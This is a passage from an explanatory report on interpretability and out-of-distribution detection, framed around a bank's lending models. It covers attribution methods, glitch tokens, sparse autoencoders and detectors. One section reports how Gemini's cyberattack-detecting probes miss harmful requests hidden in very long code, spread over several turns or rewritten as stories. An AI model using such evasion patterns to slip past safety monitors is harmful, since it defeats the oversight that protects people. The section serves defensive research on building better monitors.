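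In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) doubt that Shapley values suit people's reasons for wanting explanations, and argue that fixing their problems introduces further complications, such as the need for causal reasoning. Which scores suit the bank depends mostly on its purpose. Scores that are true to the model suit an audit of its network, while conditional values suit a study of what makes borrowers repay but cannot show which inputs the network uses.

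### Recent remedies

Li and Ting (2025), in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, explain predictions without altering any inputs. For each input, their method estimates how common the applicant's value is among cases the network puts in the same class, and how common it is among the others. The score is the difference between the two estimated densities. The method requires only the network's predictions on real cases.

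They tested it on ten data sets, using neural networks for two sets of images and other classifiers for the rest. The deletion test replaces inputs with random values, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and averages the probability of the original class over these steps. A good ranking makes that probability fall quickly, so a lower average is better. The insertion test puts the inputs back in the same order, so a higher average is better.

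| Method | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Li and Ting | 0.32 | 0.77 |
| DLIME, which fits its formula to real neighbours | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| Shapley values with independent replacement | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Random ranking | 0.57 | 0.58 |

The improvement is large, but the tests fill inputs with random values, so they also measure how the classifiers behave on inputs unlike the data. Li and Ting reply that their requirement applies to building an explanation, not to testing one. A more basic limitation is that the method looks at one input at a time. Suppose the network approves applicants when exactly one of two independent yes-or-no inputs is true, and each is true half the time. Each input is then true equally often among approved and rejected applicants, so both get a score of zero, although the decision depends entirely on them.

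*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, from July 2026, leaves the choice of method open and proposes a ten-item checklist for reporting it. The items include the exact output explained, the source of replacement values, how missing inputs are handled, the number of samples, and the known weaknesses that apply. One worked example, for a credit risk model with 14 inputs, reports that the replacement values came from 1,000 training cases and warns that income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71. The paper does not test by experiment whether the checklist improves explanations. The checklist also has no item for how far the queries lie from the data, but the bank could easily add one.

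A third approach is to ensure that the altered inputs fall within the network's training range. Blanking out part of an input can bias the output by itself. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) reports that covering unimportant areas of medical images pushed a classifier towards "healthy" even when the tumour was still visible. Its method corrects the outputs afterwards.

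Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, deal with the problem during training. Their language model, Steerling-8B, learns by filling in words that the training program has hidden behind a mask symbol. The program hides anything from none of the words to all of them, so an explanation that masks a word puts the model in a situation it has met many times. (The model also explains its outputs through internal features, a subject for the next section.)

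Steerling-8B scored within about 10 percent of the average benchmark results of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training. These benchmarks measure the model's performance, not whether its attributions are accurate. The attribution method also relies on inputs that were not part of training. To score a word, the software moves in small steps from the numbers that represent the mask to those that represent the word, adding up the slopes of the output. The model was trained on masks and real words, but not on the blends between them. Replacing the word with a mask would avoid these blends.

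The bank could train its own network with randomly chosen inputs marked as missing. In the x₁ = x₂ example, the network would learn to output 1 if it received either input alone and that input was 1, and 0 if it received neither. The Shapley values would be 0.5 each, without any borrowed values. But these Shapley values would describe only this network, so the bank would have to use it for lending decisions too.

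### How to check an attribution

The bank can save the queries behind an explanation, score each one with a joint measure such as Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour distance, and compare the scores with those of real customers it held out of training. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) makes a similar comparison using density estimates and statistics that measure the difference between two whole samples. A score for each query is more useful here because an average can hide a minority of very strange queries.

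Take the earlier example of standardised income and spending with a correlation of 0.9, and an applicant at (2, 2). If the software keeps the income and borrows someone else's spending, z, the query's squared Mahalanobis distance is

D² = 4 + (z − 1.8)²/0.19

If the inputs are jointly normal, only 1 percent of customers have a D² above 9.2, but about 79 percent of these queries do. For an average applicant at (0, 0), about 19 percent of the queries are above 9.2. The same method on the same network can therefore be much less trustworthy for one applicant than for another.

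When too many queries lie far from the data, the bank can treat the correlated inputs as one and take both values from the same customer. The pair then gets a single score, which is 1 for both f and g in the x₁ = x₂ example. With more inputs, the pair may still be an unusual combination with the rest of the application, so the bank should measure the queries' distances from the data again.

The other check is to train several more networks on the same data from different starting weights, and repeat the explanation for the same applicant with each. Before comparing the results, the bank needs to know how much the scores vary between runs on the same network and applicant, because LIME and KernelSHAP both use random samples. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that this uncertainty in LIME is too large to ignore. Patel measured this variation by rerunning each method on the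 same model and cases, then put people's ages into a few groups to see whether the scores for age changed by more than they had between reruns. KernelSHAP's scores did in all six versions of the test, and LIME's did in only two.

If the scores differ between networks by more than this noise, while the networks predict equally well, the data do not determine the explanation. A score of 6 may still be true of the network the bank uses, but it can't be taken as a fact about borrowers. Agreement between the networks is weaker evidence, as it is with predictions. Conditional values agree whenever the networks agree on the data, so their agreement does not show that the networks would treat an unusual applicant the same way.

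## Language models: coverage of text and of internal activations

Suppose the bank also asks applicants for a letter about their plans and uses a language model to judge whether each plan is realistic. The bank can compare an applicant's debt share with the minimum and maximum in the training data, but it can't do this with a letter. It also can't look up what the language model's training data covered, because the developer that sold it the model hasn't published that data.

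### What can stand in for a range

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the letter into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. These numbers are only labels, so tokens 5,000 and 5,001 need not be similar in meaning. The model then looks up a learned list of numbers for each token. The bank could compute ranges for these lists, but every text consists of tokens from the vocabulary, so even random typing would fall within those ranges.

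Looking at whole sequences of tokens causes the opposite problem. The vocabulary of Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, has 128,256 entries, which allow about 10⁵¹ different sequences of just ten tokens. Almost every letter is therefore new. If the bank treated each letter as its own category, the method it used for unseen occupations would put nearly all future letters outside the training set. It has to group letters by broader properties instead:

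| Stand-in for a range | What the bank records | When a new letter is outside |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Number of tokens | It is longer than any letter in the tests |
| Number of turns | Messages before the model's answer | There are more than in any test |
| Language, format, subject | A label for each | The tests lack the label or the combination |
| Rare tokens | Tokens the model handles badly | It contains one of them |
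| Activations | Numbers inside the model | They are far from those for letters in the tests |

Without the pretraining data, the bank has to compare new letters with letters it has tested the model on. If the tested letters are a random sample, the bank can use the earlier formulas for ranges and categories to estimate how often a new letter will be longer than all of them or have a combination of labels that none of them has.

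Language should be labelled separately because training data are spread so unevenly across languages. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, report that where developers have released or described a model's training data, English often makes up at least 90 percent of it. They cite the "Bender Rule", which asks researchers to name the languages they studied. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) warns that performance can drop abruptly when the language changes or the text uses highly specialised jargon.

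Some changes don't show up in any of these labels. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists new laws and new software tools among the shifts that affect language models. A letter that relies on a recent tax change may look just like older letters even though it should be judged differently, which is an example of the concept drift described earlier.

### Rare and untrained tokens

*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which removing a space changes a model's answer. When asked about "fort awesome", the model described a library of icons, but when asked about "fortawesome", it described a game about building forts. The tokenizer has a single token for "fortawesome", which the model handles badly.

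Researchers call these glitch tokens. Tang and colleagues looked for them by asking models to repeat each token in the vocabulary, spell it and count its characters. Llama-3.1-8B failed at least one of these tests on 17.17 percent of its vocabulary, and Qwen3.8-27B, a larger and newer model, did so on 11.86 percent. Models can miscount the letters even in common words, so some failures probably have other causes. Tang and colleagues also cite reports of glitch tokens in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, so the problem persists in newer models.

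*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) attributes glitch tokens to their occurring too rarely in the pretraining data for the model to learn stable numbers for them. A token can be in the vocabulary but rare in training because building the vocabulary is a separate step. *From Where Words Come* (2026) found that 44 percent of the under-trained tokens in StarCoder2, a model for computer code, came from variable names and their parts. It argues that developers could avoid many such tokens by limiting how much a few large code collections influence the vocabulary.

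*GlitchPatch* replaces a glitch token with smaller tokens that spell the same text. Across ten models, this fixed an average of 85.10 percent of the failing tokens without changing the model. Whether training covers a text therefore depends partly on how the tokenizer splits it.

Splitting a familiar word can also cause failures. When Tang and colleagues stopped Qwen's tokenizer from forming the glitch token "rastructure", it could no longer build the normal token "Infrastructure" and used three pieces instead. The model then failed the tests on that word. Removing all of Llama's glitch tokens in this way fixed 36.82 percent of them but broke 9.73 percent of the normal ones, so the share of failing tokens rose to 18.91 percent.

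### Does broad pretraining turn most use into interpolation?

According to *BEACONS* (Gorard, Hakim and Juno, 2026), developers pretrain the largest models on so much varied data that many seemingly unrelated tasks lie inside or close to the data's convex hull. The models can then do well on these tasks by "mere interpolation". If this is right, most of the bank's letters should be safe.

Taken literally, the argument conflicts with the earlier result that in high dimensions almost every new point is outside the hull. It makes more sense as a claim that most new texts are close to something in the training data in the ways that matter.

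Some experiments suggest that training needn't cover everything. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025), transformers, the type of network behind most language models, learned to infer a linear function from examples in the prompt. Each function corresponds to a direction in space, and training used only directions within a certain angle of a chosen one. Once that angle reached about 120 degrees, the networks did well in every direction. But directions within 120 degrees make up three-quarters of all directions in three dimensions, and more in higher dimensions, so training left out relatively few.

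Small changes to ordinary text can still make language models much less accurate. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) added typos to questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. Putting a typo in each of 5 percent of the words lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 66.7 to 51.0 percent and that of GPT-4o mini from 82.1 to 74.9 percent. GPT-5-thinking-nano, which reasons before it answers, fell from 91.3 to 86.5 percent, even though its reasoning usually suggested it had detected the typos.

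All three models are small or older, and the strongest current ones may lose less accuracy. But the web is full of typos, and the questions kept their language, subject and format, so they were still inside the training range by most of the stand-ins in the table. A bank that tested its model only on neatly typed letters could therefore overestimate its accuracy on hurried ones.

Giving a model more context can also make a wrong rule easier to learn. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) compares models that work on one subproblem at a time with models that have their whole chain of reasoning in context. Given enough data, the full-context models were about as accurate on familiar problems. They could do worse outside the training domain, because the extra context sometimes made a wrong rule simpler to describe than the intended one. Biderman and colleagues also point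 to several results in which models could reliably combine only concepts that had appeared in diverse contexts during training.

I think the interpolation argument is a good explanation of why language models work on so many tasks, but the bank can't use it to determine which letters are close enough to the training data. A high benchmark score doesn't show this either, since *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that the benchmark may resemble the pretraining data. The bank still has to measure errors on its own letters, separately for each group.

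### Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and probes

To explain how a model judges a letter, researchers often train a smaller tool on the model's activations. The simplest is a *probe*, a classifier that predicts a property of the text from the activations, such as whether the applicant mentions losing a job. It learns from texts that people or other models have labelled.

A *sparse autoencoder* describes an activation x as a mixture of a few items from a large learned dictionary. It first computes how strongly each item, called a feature, is present, then uses those strengths z to rebuild the activation:

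z = ReLU(Wx + b), rebuilt activation = Dz

The columns of D are the features' directions. Training adjusts W, b and D to make ‖x − Dz‖² + λ Σ zᵢ small. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second keeps most strengths at zero. Researchers then name each feature, for example "mentions of debt", after reading the texts that activate it.

A *transcoder* has the same form as a sparse autoencoder, but it reconstructs the output of one block of the model from that block's input. It therefore describes a step of the computation rather than the state at one point.

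An explanation made with these tools depends on the training data of both the tool and the model, and the tool's data are usually much narrower. For Llama 3.1 8B, Suresh and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder trained on activations from one collection of a million chatbot conversations. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) points out that such training does not guarantee how features behave on other kinds of text.

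Methods for identifying concepts in activations can also fail on combinations missing from their training data. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) describes a small test with three concepts, where the training data paired the first with the second and the second with the third, but never the first with the third. Sparse autoencoders failed to recover the missing pair, even when they were trained with the right answers for the other pairs. Sparse coding, which searches for the best mixture of concepts separately for each input instead of using a fixed formula, did recover it. Linear probes also failed on new combinations when there were more concepts than dimensions.

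A sparse autoencoder can also give a distance for text. The "energy score" of Suresh and colleagues is

F(x) = ‖x − Dz‖²/s + Σ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ)

where s is the median reconstruction error in training and pᵢ is the share of training examples in which feature i was active. The score is high if the autoencoder rebuilds the activation badly or needs unusual features. A feature that was active in one of 1,000 training examples has a weight of 6.9, while one that was active in half of them has a weight of zero.

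For a small language model trained only on simple stories without typos, a sparse autoencoder used nearly 30 percent more features when every word contained a typo. Typos also increased the number of active features in Llama. A high number of active features shows that a text is unusual for the autoencoder, but the language model may have been trained on many similar texts.

### When the model starts using other directions

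*Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives a geometric account of why these dictionaries fail on new kinds of text. A model's activations vary mostly along a limited number of directions, which the paper calls the active subspace. A dictionary trained on one kind of text learns the active subspace for that text. When the kind of text changes, the active subspace rotates, but the dictionary still describes the old one.

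To find the active subspace, they compute the second-moment matrix M, the average of hhᵀ over many activations h. Its eigenvectors are the main directions, and its eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on show how much activity lies along each. The subspace consists of the first r directions. The gap between the old and new subspaces is at most

(2/eigengap) × ‖M_new − M_old‖

The eigengap, λᵣ − λᵣ₊₁, is the drop in activity from the last direction in the subspace to the first one outside it, computed on the original text.

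Suppose each activation has two numbers and r is 1. On the original text, M has eigenvalues 4 and 1, so the eigengap is 3. If new text rotates the whole pattern by 15 degrees, M changes by 1.10. The formula shows that the gap is at most 0.73, and the actual gap is 0.37.

If the eigenvalues were 4 and 3.9, a change of only 0.14 could swap them and turn the main direction by 90 degrees. The old direction would still capture 3.9 units of activity instead of 4, so a large gap is not always a serious problem. Lim and colleagues prove separate limits on the loss of activity. These limits grow with the square of the gap and also depend on the eigenvalues.

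Their remedy first rotates the dictionary into the new subspace while changing it as little as possible. It then adjusts the features' directions so that the same feature strengths reconstruct the new activations more accurately. This needs only about 2,000 prompts and 2,048 activations from the new text, with no labels, and takes 0.5 seconds for GPT-2 Small.

To measure faithfulness, they removed the 32 most important features and recorded how far the model's score for its original answer fell, as a fraction of the fall with every feature removed. Higher counts as better. For a transcoder on GPT-2 Small, the results were:

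| New text | Gap before realigning | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later web pages | 6.17 | 1.017 | 1.494 |
| Financial filings | 9.79 | 1.025 | 1.618 |
| Prompts that tend to cause false statements | 9.97 | 0.737 | 0.963 |

On the original text, the gap between the dictionary and the active subspace was already 5.89, and the largest possible value is 11.31.

The rise from 0.737 to 0.963 is substantial. On the other two kinds of text, the original transcoder already scored above 1, which means that removing 32 features had more effect than removing all the features, so it is hard to say what a further rise to 1.494 or 1.618 adds. The gap alone did not predict faithfulness, because it was nearly the same for financial filings as for the third kind of text, and only the third had a low score.

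Similarly, on the third kind of text, rotating the dictionary without the second step closed the gap completely, but the score fell from 0.74 to 0.44. The second step without the rotation raised the score to 0.85. The theory also fits sparse autoencoders less well. On its own training text, GPT-2's sparse autoencoder had a gap of 9.76, compared with about 10.8 for two random subspaces of that size.

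Most of the experiments used GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1.4B, which are tiny by current standards. In the one test on a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, the score rose only from 0.7892 to 0.7936. Realigning can also change what a feature does, so names given to features beforehand may no longer fit. For a prompt that should lead to "American", three features together pushed the model away from words for nationalities before realigning and towards them afterwards.

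### Probes that miss attacks in long texts

Length is one of the few properties of text that has a range, and probes can fail badly beyond it. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts and conversations. The tests included harmful requests that they had placed in large amounts of code. They used the same kind of process to produce harmless prompts, which averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

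| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| New design, trained on short prompts | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to judge the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

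The linear probe scores every token and averages the scores. Suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens that score 5 each, and the rest of a 900,000-token prompt scores −1 per token. The average is −0.999, so the request has almost no effect. An attention probe weights some tokens more than others, but hundreds of thousands of other tokens can still outweigh the request.

The new design takes a weighted average over every stretch of ten neighbouring tokens and uses the highest average, which is still 5 in the example. A longer text has more stretches, so the risk is higher that one of them scores high by chance. A related design that used the highest score of any single token missed only 0.4 percent of long attacks but raised false alarms on 7.8 percent of long harmless prompts. In a version with twice as many parts, false alarms reached 82 percent.

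Training on long prompts worked best in this comparison, but it took 22 times the resources. The new design did nearly as well without long prompts because it was based on an understanding of why length was a problem. Similarly, the networks described earlier could continue a pattern to new positions only if their position encodings had the right period.

The design still missed 26 percent of attacks that developed over several turns, even though the training data included such conversations. It also missed 42 percent of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. Kramár and colleagues conclude that probes need both a suitable design and diverse training data. Google has used the findings to deploy probes in Gemini.

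### How many kinds of text a probe needs

Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, studied what diversity means in practice. Labelled real conversations are scarce, so developers often ask a language model to write the training examples. Checkervarty trained probes on 10 to 590 such examples for three tasks: detecting high-stakes situations, detecting replies that could harm someone, and checking whether a reply followed the user's instructions. The experiment used four models to write the examples, probed four models, and tested the probes on fourteen sets of conversations.

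To compare the tasks, Checkervarty estimated how many training examples a probe needed to make half of its total improvement. The median was 22 for high-stakes situations, 22 for harmful replies and 164 for instruction-following. Instruction-following was not much harder than the other tasks within any one kind of conversation. When the training examples were all the same kind of conversation as the test, the medians were about 7, 7 and 11.

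The difference came mainly from how well a probe trained on one kind of example worked on another. A probe trained on one kind of high-stakes conversation ranked a positive example of another kind above a negative one 98 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The figure was 86 percent for harmful replies and 80 percent for instruction-following. A probe trained to detect needless refusals, for example, may miss a reply that contradicts a document.

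This suggests a test that the bank could run before collecting much data. It would list the K kinds of letter it expects, gather a few examples of each, and measure how well a probe trained on one kind ranks the others. If T is that figure as a fraction, Checkervarty estimates that a mixed training set needs this many times as many examples as a set of a single kind:

1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

With six kinds and T at 0.80, the rule gives 3, while the measured median for instruction-following was about 5. The estimate was within a factor of two in twelve of fourteen cases with real conversations and eight of thirteen with generated ones. That is precise enough for planning, but the evidence covers only three tasks, and the rule omits any kind of letter that nobody thought to list.

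Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe each text by the angles between its activations and those of several hundred reference texts. Every model can process the same reference texts, so a probe that uses these angles can, under the right conditions, work on a model it was not trained on. On average, the transferred probes kept at least 85 percent of their advantage over guessing.

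The average combines tasks with very different results. The probes' ranking score for predicting correct answers to MMLU exam questions fell only from 96.2 to 95.9 percent on a new model. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, it fell from 89.1 to 72.5 percent, losing more than two-fifths of its advantage over guessing. Good transfer to a new model on one task is therefore weak evidence of good transfer on another.

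### Guarantees for descriptions of single units

Researchers also describe what a single unit or feature responds to, usually by comparing its activations on a set of test inputs with a list of concepts. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a bound on the error of such a comparison. The proof assumes that the list of concepts is finite and that the test inputs are drawn independently from the distribution the description is meant to cover.

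Suppose the measure is accuracy, the share of inputs on which the unit and the concept agree. With n test inputs and C concepts, every measured accuracy is within

√(log(2C/δ) / 2n)

of its true value, with probability at least 1 − δ. For 10,000 inputs, 1,000 concepts and 95 percent confidence, this is 2.3 percentage points. The concept that scores highest in the test is then at most 4.6 points worse than the best one on the list.

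Rare concepts need far more data under some measures. One such measure is how well the unit ranks inputs with the concept above those without it. If the concept appears in one input out of 1,000, the same 10,000 inputs give a limit of 73 points, which is useless, and getting back to 2.3 points would take about 10 million inputs. Accuracy doesn't require this extra data, but it can be misleading because a unit that never responds would still be 99.9 percent accurate for such a concept.

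Yan and colleagues also repeat the comparison on 100 random resamples of the test inputs and report the set of concepts that wins most often. If the right concept is on the list and leads the others by a known margin, they can calculate a minimum probability that the set contains it. Their experiments used image networks, but the theory also covers features of sparse autoencoders and linear probes.

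Resampling can't correct for test inputs that come from the wrong distribution. For example, a unit in a chest X-ray network might seem to detect cloudy areas in the lung but really respond to a hospital's markings. If cloudy lungs and markings always occur together in the test images, every resample could give the same wrong answer. Determining which one the unit responds to requires images that have one without the other.

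### How to report an internal explanation

An internal explanation should come with a statement of the texts that its makers used to train the tool, the texts on which they tested it, and relevant kinds that they have not tested. For three of the tools in this section, the statement might begin like this:

| Tool | Trained on | Tested on | Example of what the tests leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lim and colleagues' GPT-2 transcoder | General web pages | Later web pages, financial filings, prompts that tend to cause false statements | Other languages |
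| Kramár and colleagues' new probe design | Short prompts and conversations, including some about hacking | Long prompts, conversations, disguised attacks | The model's own replies |
| Checkervarty's probes | Conversations written by language models | Fourteen sets of conversations | Conversations over 1,024 tokens |

The statement should also name the model version and the layer the tool reads, since an update to the model can change its activations. The statement should give a separate score for each kind of text.

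The bank might describe a probe that detects job losses in applicants' letters like this (with invented numbers): "We trained this probe on 600 short English letters from 2026. It missed 6 of 150 job losses in other letters of that kind, and 9 of 60 in letters longer than any in training. We have not tested it on other languages, on letters that contain tables, or on exchanges of several messages."

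## What goes wrong in use and how to detect it

Once the bank starts scoring real applicants, it no longer controls the inputs, and it doesn't know the right answers at the time of scoring. A range check on the inputs can catch some failures, but it misses many.

### Failures in ordinary use

The simplest failure occurs when an input value is beyond the training range. For example, the linear probe for Gemini was trained on short prompts and missed 99 percent of attacks in very long ones. A check on prompt length would have flagged these attacks, but also every long harmless prompt.

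A network can also fail when familiar input values appear in an unfamiliar combination. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, tested a network that controls a simulated robot from camera images and written instructions. It completed 57 of 100 attempts with normal images, but 17 of 100 when a black rectangle covered part of each image. A range check on the pixels would not have flagged any of these images, because black is an ordinary pixel value.

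Waymo's robotaxi recall in June 2026 may be a similar case from real traffic. The company recalled almost 4,000 cars because their software could fail to recognise construction zones and ramp closures on freeways, according to ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026). Some cars drove past ramp-closure signs into the zones, as CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports. Waymo kept operating as normal on surface streets, so the trouble may have been the combination of construction and freeways. A shortage of such scenes in the training data could explain this, but so could other software faults. Checking speed or road type separately would probably not have helped, since the cars already drove on freeways.

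Sometimes the inputs leave out an important condition. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and Fortune (2025) reported that some Waymo cars stopped in intersections. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed.

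In a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point during the outage. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, some of which had other causes, such as congestion.

A range check in each car would not have prevented the backlog, because Waymo had designed the cars to handle dark traffic signals. Individual cars apparently lacked information that the lights were out across a large part of the city. Waymo has since added a way to mark a whole region as blacked out. The remote staff also contributed to the problem, so the whole system failed, not just a network.

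The relation between the inputs and the outcome can change because of a condition that is missing from the inputs. For example, a request for confirmation usually brought a quick answer in smaller outages, but on 20 December the same request at the same kind of intersection could leave a car blocking traffic.

The COVID-19 case study described earlier, where coverage fell as low as 12 percent in later use, may be another example of a changed relation. Unfamiliar inputs may have caused part of the drop, and a range check could have caught only that part.

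### When software searches for the best input

Suppose the bank also has a network that predicts the profit on a loan, and uses software to find the terms with the highest prediction. If 1,000 sets of terms are equally profitable, and the network's errors on them are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of $100, the predicted profit on the terms the software picks will be about $320 too high on average. This is because the highest prediction usually has a large positive error. Errors also tend to be larger where training data are sparse, so the software is likely to pick terms there.

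Schweidtmann and colleagues showed this with a known function of two inputs. They trained small networks on eight differently shaped sets of points, then searched for the input with the lowest predicted output. When they limited the search to the convex hull of a banana-shaped set, the search returned a point outside the banana, where the network predicted −5.2 but the true value was about 3.3. When they limited it with a one-class support vector machine instead, the search returned a point where the network predicted −4.3 and was off by 0.11.

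A range check would have accepted the bad point, since everything inside the hull is also inside both ranges. The hull led to clearly larger errors than the one-class limit in five of the eight sets and about the same errors in the other three. In one of the five, the points filled a box, but a few stray ones stretched the hull. The error there was 2.14 with the hull and 0.07 with the one-class limit.

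With the better limit and an efficient formulation of the problem, each search took less than a second. Schweidtmann and colleagues also tried the method on about 10,000 records from a sulphur recovery plant in Italy, where the data had several holes and a separate cluster. In 0.33 seconds, the software recommended a scaled air flow of 0.266, above the recent values of 0.174 to 0.198. They had no physical model of the plant, so they could not check whether this was a good recommendation.

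### Checks on the inputs

Elton (2020), in *Self-explaining AI as an alternative to interpretable AI*, proposed that AI systems should have a "warning light" for inputs outside the region where the model works well. The light could, for example, come on when an input falls outside the convex hull of the training data, after reducing the number of dimensions if necessary. Elton found it remarkable that chemists had used such methods for years while most other fields had not adopted them.

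Before any scaling or clipping, the bank's software can first run simpler checks that every field is present and has the right type and unit, that every category appeared in training, and that every number is within its training range. These checks are fast and give the loan officer a specific reason for an alarm, such as "debt share 0.8, highest in training 0.5".

The bank should also count how many applications fail the range check each day. Suppose 10,000 arrive each day and 2.6 percent usually fall outside at least one range, which is the limit calculated earlier for 13 inputs and 1,000 past customers. About 260 will fail on a normal day, and chance will rarely change that number by more than 50. If 400 fail, something has probably changed, perhaps the applicants or the units in one of the fields, even if each application looks plausible by itself.

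This kind of count can reveal a condition that isn't visible in any single input. Waymo has added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals, so that its staff can respond sooner to a large outage.

### Distance and confidence scores

Ranges are of little use for images, so detectors usually compute a score from the network itself. Confidence scores use the network's outputs, such as the highest class probability. Distance scores measure how far the input's learned features are from those of the training images.

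Wang and Xiao (2026), in *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compared 18 detectors on OpenOOD, a widely used benchmark. It mixes images of the classes a network has learned with images from other sources. The "near" images resemble the training images, while the "far" ones are more obviously different, such as close-ups of textures. The table shows the percentage of familiar images that a detector flags by mistake when its cut-off is low enough to catch 95 percent of the unfamiliar ones:

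| Score | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 65.7 | 51.5 | 48.2 | 31.7 |
| Energy, which combines the scores for all classes | 68.6 | 38.4 | 61.3 | 41.7 |
| Scale, which rescales the features first | 59.8 | 16.5 | 80.5 | 67.5 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 65.2 | 39.7 | 47.2 | 29.4 |
| Angle to the nearest class average | 67.9 | 21.7 | 37.3 | 27.8 |
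| Distance to nearest neighbours | not tested | not tested | 34.0 | 24.3 |

The detector Scale had the fewest false alarms of the 16 tested on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small photographs, it had the second most false alarms of the 18 tested. A bank that chose a detector by its rank on one benchmark could end up with one of the worst for its own data.

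Wang and Xiao also prove that no change to a score can improve detection for all possible data. A change that never alters how inputs are ranked has no effect on how well the score separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. A change that reverses the ranking of two inputs makes the score worse on data where the old order was correct. In one experiment, they adjusted a detector and raised the rate at which it ranked a familiar ImageNet image above an unfamiliar one from 71.8 to 72.9 percent. The same adjustment made the ranking worse in all nine runs on three other data sets.

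Near cases are also difficult for detectors built on newer networks that connect images with text. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports a false-positive rate of 60.9 percent on a set of near images and 18.2 percent on textures. When CIFAR-100 photographs were the familiar images, the rate was 60.1 percent for the similar CIFAR-10 photographs and 0.01 percent for handwritten digits.

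### Recording the range of hidden activations

A monitor can also check ranges inside the network. It records the lowest and highest activation of each hidden unit on a set of familiar inputs, then raises an alarm when a new input produces an activation outside any unit's recorded range.

The earlier two-input loan network has two hidden units, ReLU(x₁ − 0.5·x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − 0.4), where x₁ is the credit history and x₂ is the debt share. Among past customers, the first unit ranges from 0 to 1 and the second from 0 to 0.1. A debt share of 0.7 raises the second unit to 0.3, which sets off the alarm because it is above its past maximum of 0.1.

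But the monitor raises no alarm for the applicant with a history of 0.1 and a debt share of 0.45, who is outside the convex hull, because the activations, 0 and 0.05, are both within their ranges. Recording each unit's total before ReLU would not help in this case, because these totals are within their ranges too. The monitor misses unusual combinations, just as a box around the inputs does.

The monitor also needs a lot of data. If it records h units on N familiar inputs, the earlier formula for input ranges limits the chance that an ordinary new input sets it off to

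2h/(N + 1)

With 128 units and 1,000 customers, this limit is about 26 percent, and lowering it to 1 percent takes 25,599 customers. The formula requires a new applicant to be interchangeable with these customers, so the bank should use customers it held out of training. A new applicant is not interchangeable with the training customers, because the network's weights depend on them.

The closest method in Wang and Xiao's comparison is ReAct, which limits high activations before computing a confidence score. On ImageNet, its false alarm rates were 66.7 percent for images near the training data and 26.3 percent for images far from it. The rates for Energy were 68.6 and 38.4 percent, so limiting activations seems to help mainly with far images.

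A monitor can learn which activations tend to come before a failure, instead of looking for unusual ones. Mahato and Ren trained a linear classifier to do this for the robot. In failed attempts with the black rectangle covering part of the camera image, it ranked a step shortly before the failure above an earlier step 97.2 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The figure fell to 68.9 percent when they shifted the image instead. Even the 97.2 percent is probably too high, because they used the same tasks and starting positions for training and testing.

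### What the scores measure

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that better distance and confidence scores will not solve the problem of detecting out-of-distribution inputs. A distance score measures whether an input's features are unusual, and a confidence score measures whether the choice between the known classes is clear, but neither measures whether the input comes from a different distribution.

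In one experiment, a network trained to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks gave dogs very similar features to cats, because its training had never required it to tell them apart. Mahalanobis distance ranked a picture of a dog as less familiar than an image from one of the three trained classes only 53.7 percent of the time, barely better than guessing.

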